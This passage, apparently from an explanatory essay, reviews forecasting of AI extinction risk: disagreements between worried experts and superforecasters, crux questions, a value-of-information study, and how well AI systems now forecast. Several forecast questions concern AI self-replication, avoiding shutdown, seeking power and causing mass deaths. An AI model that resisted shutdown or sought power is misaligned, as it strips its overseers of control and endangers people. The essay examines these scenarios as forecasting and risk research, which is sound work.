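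One reader saw these results as strong evidence against the worried group. The reader argued that the sceptics were intelligent, that most had excellent forecasting records, and that they had little to lose by raising their estimate to 2%, so a long argument that couldn't persuade them probably wasn't good enough. But the organisers had chosen the sceptics for their low estimates, and the sceptics also failed to persuade the worried group, who had heard their arguments.

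The groups started from different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics expected it to change slowly, as it usually has. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. It also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Expecting slow change has since led superforecasters to underestimate AI progress, but this doesn't show they were wrong to distrust long arguments about what very capable AI would do.

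Much of the disagreement was about timing. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the median probabilities were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

### Questions that could change people's minds sooner

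The collaboration also looked for cruxes, which are questions that will resolve soon and whose answers would change people's long-run forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the worried group would become less worried if it didn't.

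The institute expected this answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the median participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The expected change is small partly because people who reason consistently don't expect future news to change their estimate on average. If they expected it to raise their estimate, they should raise it now. News can therefore be expected to narrow a gap only if the two groups disagree about how likely that news is.

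For example, suppose the worried group sees a 50% chance that evaluators will find dangerous abilities. It would raise its estimate of catastrophe from 20% to 24% if they do and lower it to 16% if they don't, so on average it expects its estimate to stay at 20%. If the sceptics see only a 10% chance of such a finding, they expect the worried group's estimate to fall to 16.8% on average. But they expect no change on average if they also see a 50% chance. Short-run questions could do little to bring the groups together because they disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030.

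The two groups also found different questions most informative. The worried group's were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability mattered little to either group, though they get much of the public attention. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds, so some participants may have been following their group as much as the evidence.

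McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched for cruxes more systematically in *Conditional Trees*. They asked 21 AI and existential-risk experts and three superforecasters which events would substantially change their estimate of extinction risk, then turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

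The researchers scored each question by its value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate, up or down. Even an event that would change the estimate a lot gets a low score if it almost certainly won't happen. The researchers expressed each score as a percentage of the value of learning whether AI will cause extinction.

| Question | Year | Average score |
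|---|---|---|
| AI causes many deaths and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's rights or access to services | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that is seeking power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites | Not stated | 0.28% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This is useful for anyone deciding what to monitor, but even the best question was only about a sixteenth as informative as knowing the final answer. That question is also the least useful as a warning, because people would learn its answer only after AI had killed many of them. McCaslin and colleagues note that their sample was tiny and that the forecasters had to answer very difficult questions quickly.

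Forecasters can also say in advance how they would respond to particular test results. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers at various AI research tasks by 2027. People who have written down what a result would mean will find it harder to explain away a surprise the way Tetlock's hedgehogs did.

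### Can AI forecasters build a better record?

An AI system can answer a thousand forecasting questions in a day, which might take a person years. Such a long record could help in judging forecasts of small probabilities, like those that matter for extinction. Telling a 3% risk from a 0.38% one takes at least a hundred or so questions about unlikely events, and few human forecasters have answered that many.

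AI has also become much better at forecasting. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead on ForecastBench. They noted that the statistician Nate Silver had expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to catch up with top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen had expected one or two. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often require judgement about one-off events.

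Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the age of the human forecasts and to how they were made. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although they usually do better in teams that keep revising. Good Judgment also points out that forecasters on this benchmark can see market prices, and that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. That model may have been copying the market more than forecasting.

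In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how much forecasters improved on those prices. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price given in the question, and none was clearly more accurate after allowing for the number of comparisons. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

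Dominus's analysis suggests that much of the accuracy on the market questions came from the market prices. This is a problem for both sides, because the superforecasters saw the prices too and their score depends on only 57 resolved market questions. Nobody will be able to copy a well-informed price for human extinction, since a trader who bet on it and won couldn't collect. But the live contest of summer 2026, which the professionals barely won, supports the case for parity without relying on this benchmark.

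It is less clear how well AI can forecast what would happen under particular conditions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers at the institute thought in November 2026 that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. This matters for AI risk because Carlsmith's six premises are a chain of conditional forecasts, and any estimate of how much a policy would reduce the danger is also conditional.

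Forecasts about the effects of a decision are even harder to judge, because history happens only once. If a country regulates AI and then has an accident, nobody can rerun the decade without the regulation. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference it makes. A forecaster that can't predict the effects of decisions in Freeciv probably can't predict them in the real world, but success in a game with fixed rules wouldn't prove that it can.

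AI systems have no obvious advantage in predicting AI. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. One such surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but it fits the earlier pattern of underestimates.

Researchers could test long-run forecasting by training an AI system only on text written before 1990, asking it about the next thirty years, and scoring the answers immediately. They would have to keep all later information out of the training data, and having less text would probably make the system less capable than today's. The test would also cover only decades that humanity survived. It could identify a forecaster who gave high probabilities to disasters that never came, but not one who would underestimate the first disaster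 of a new kind.
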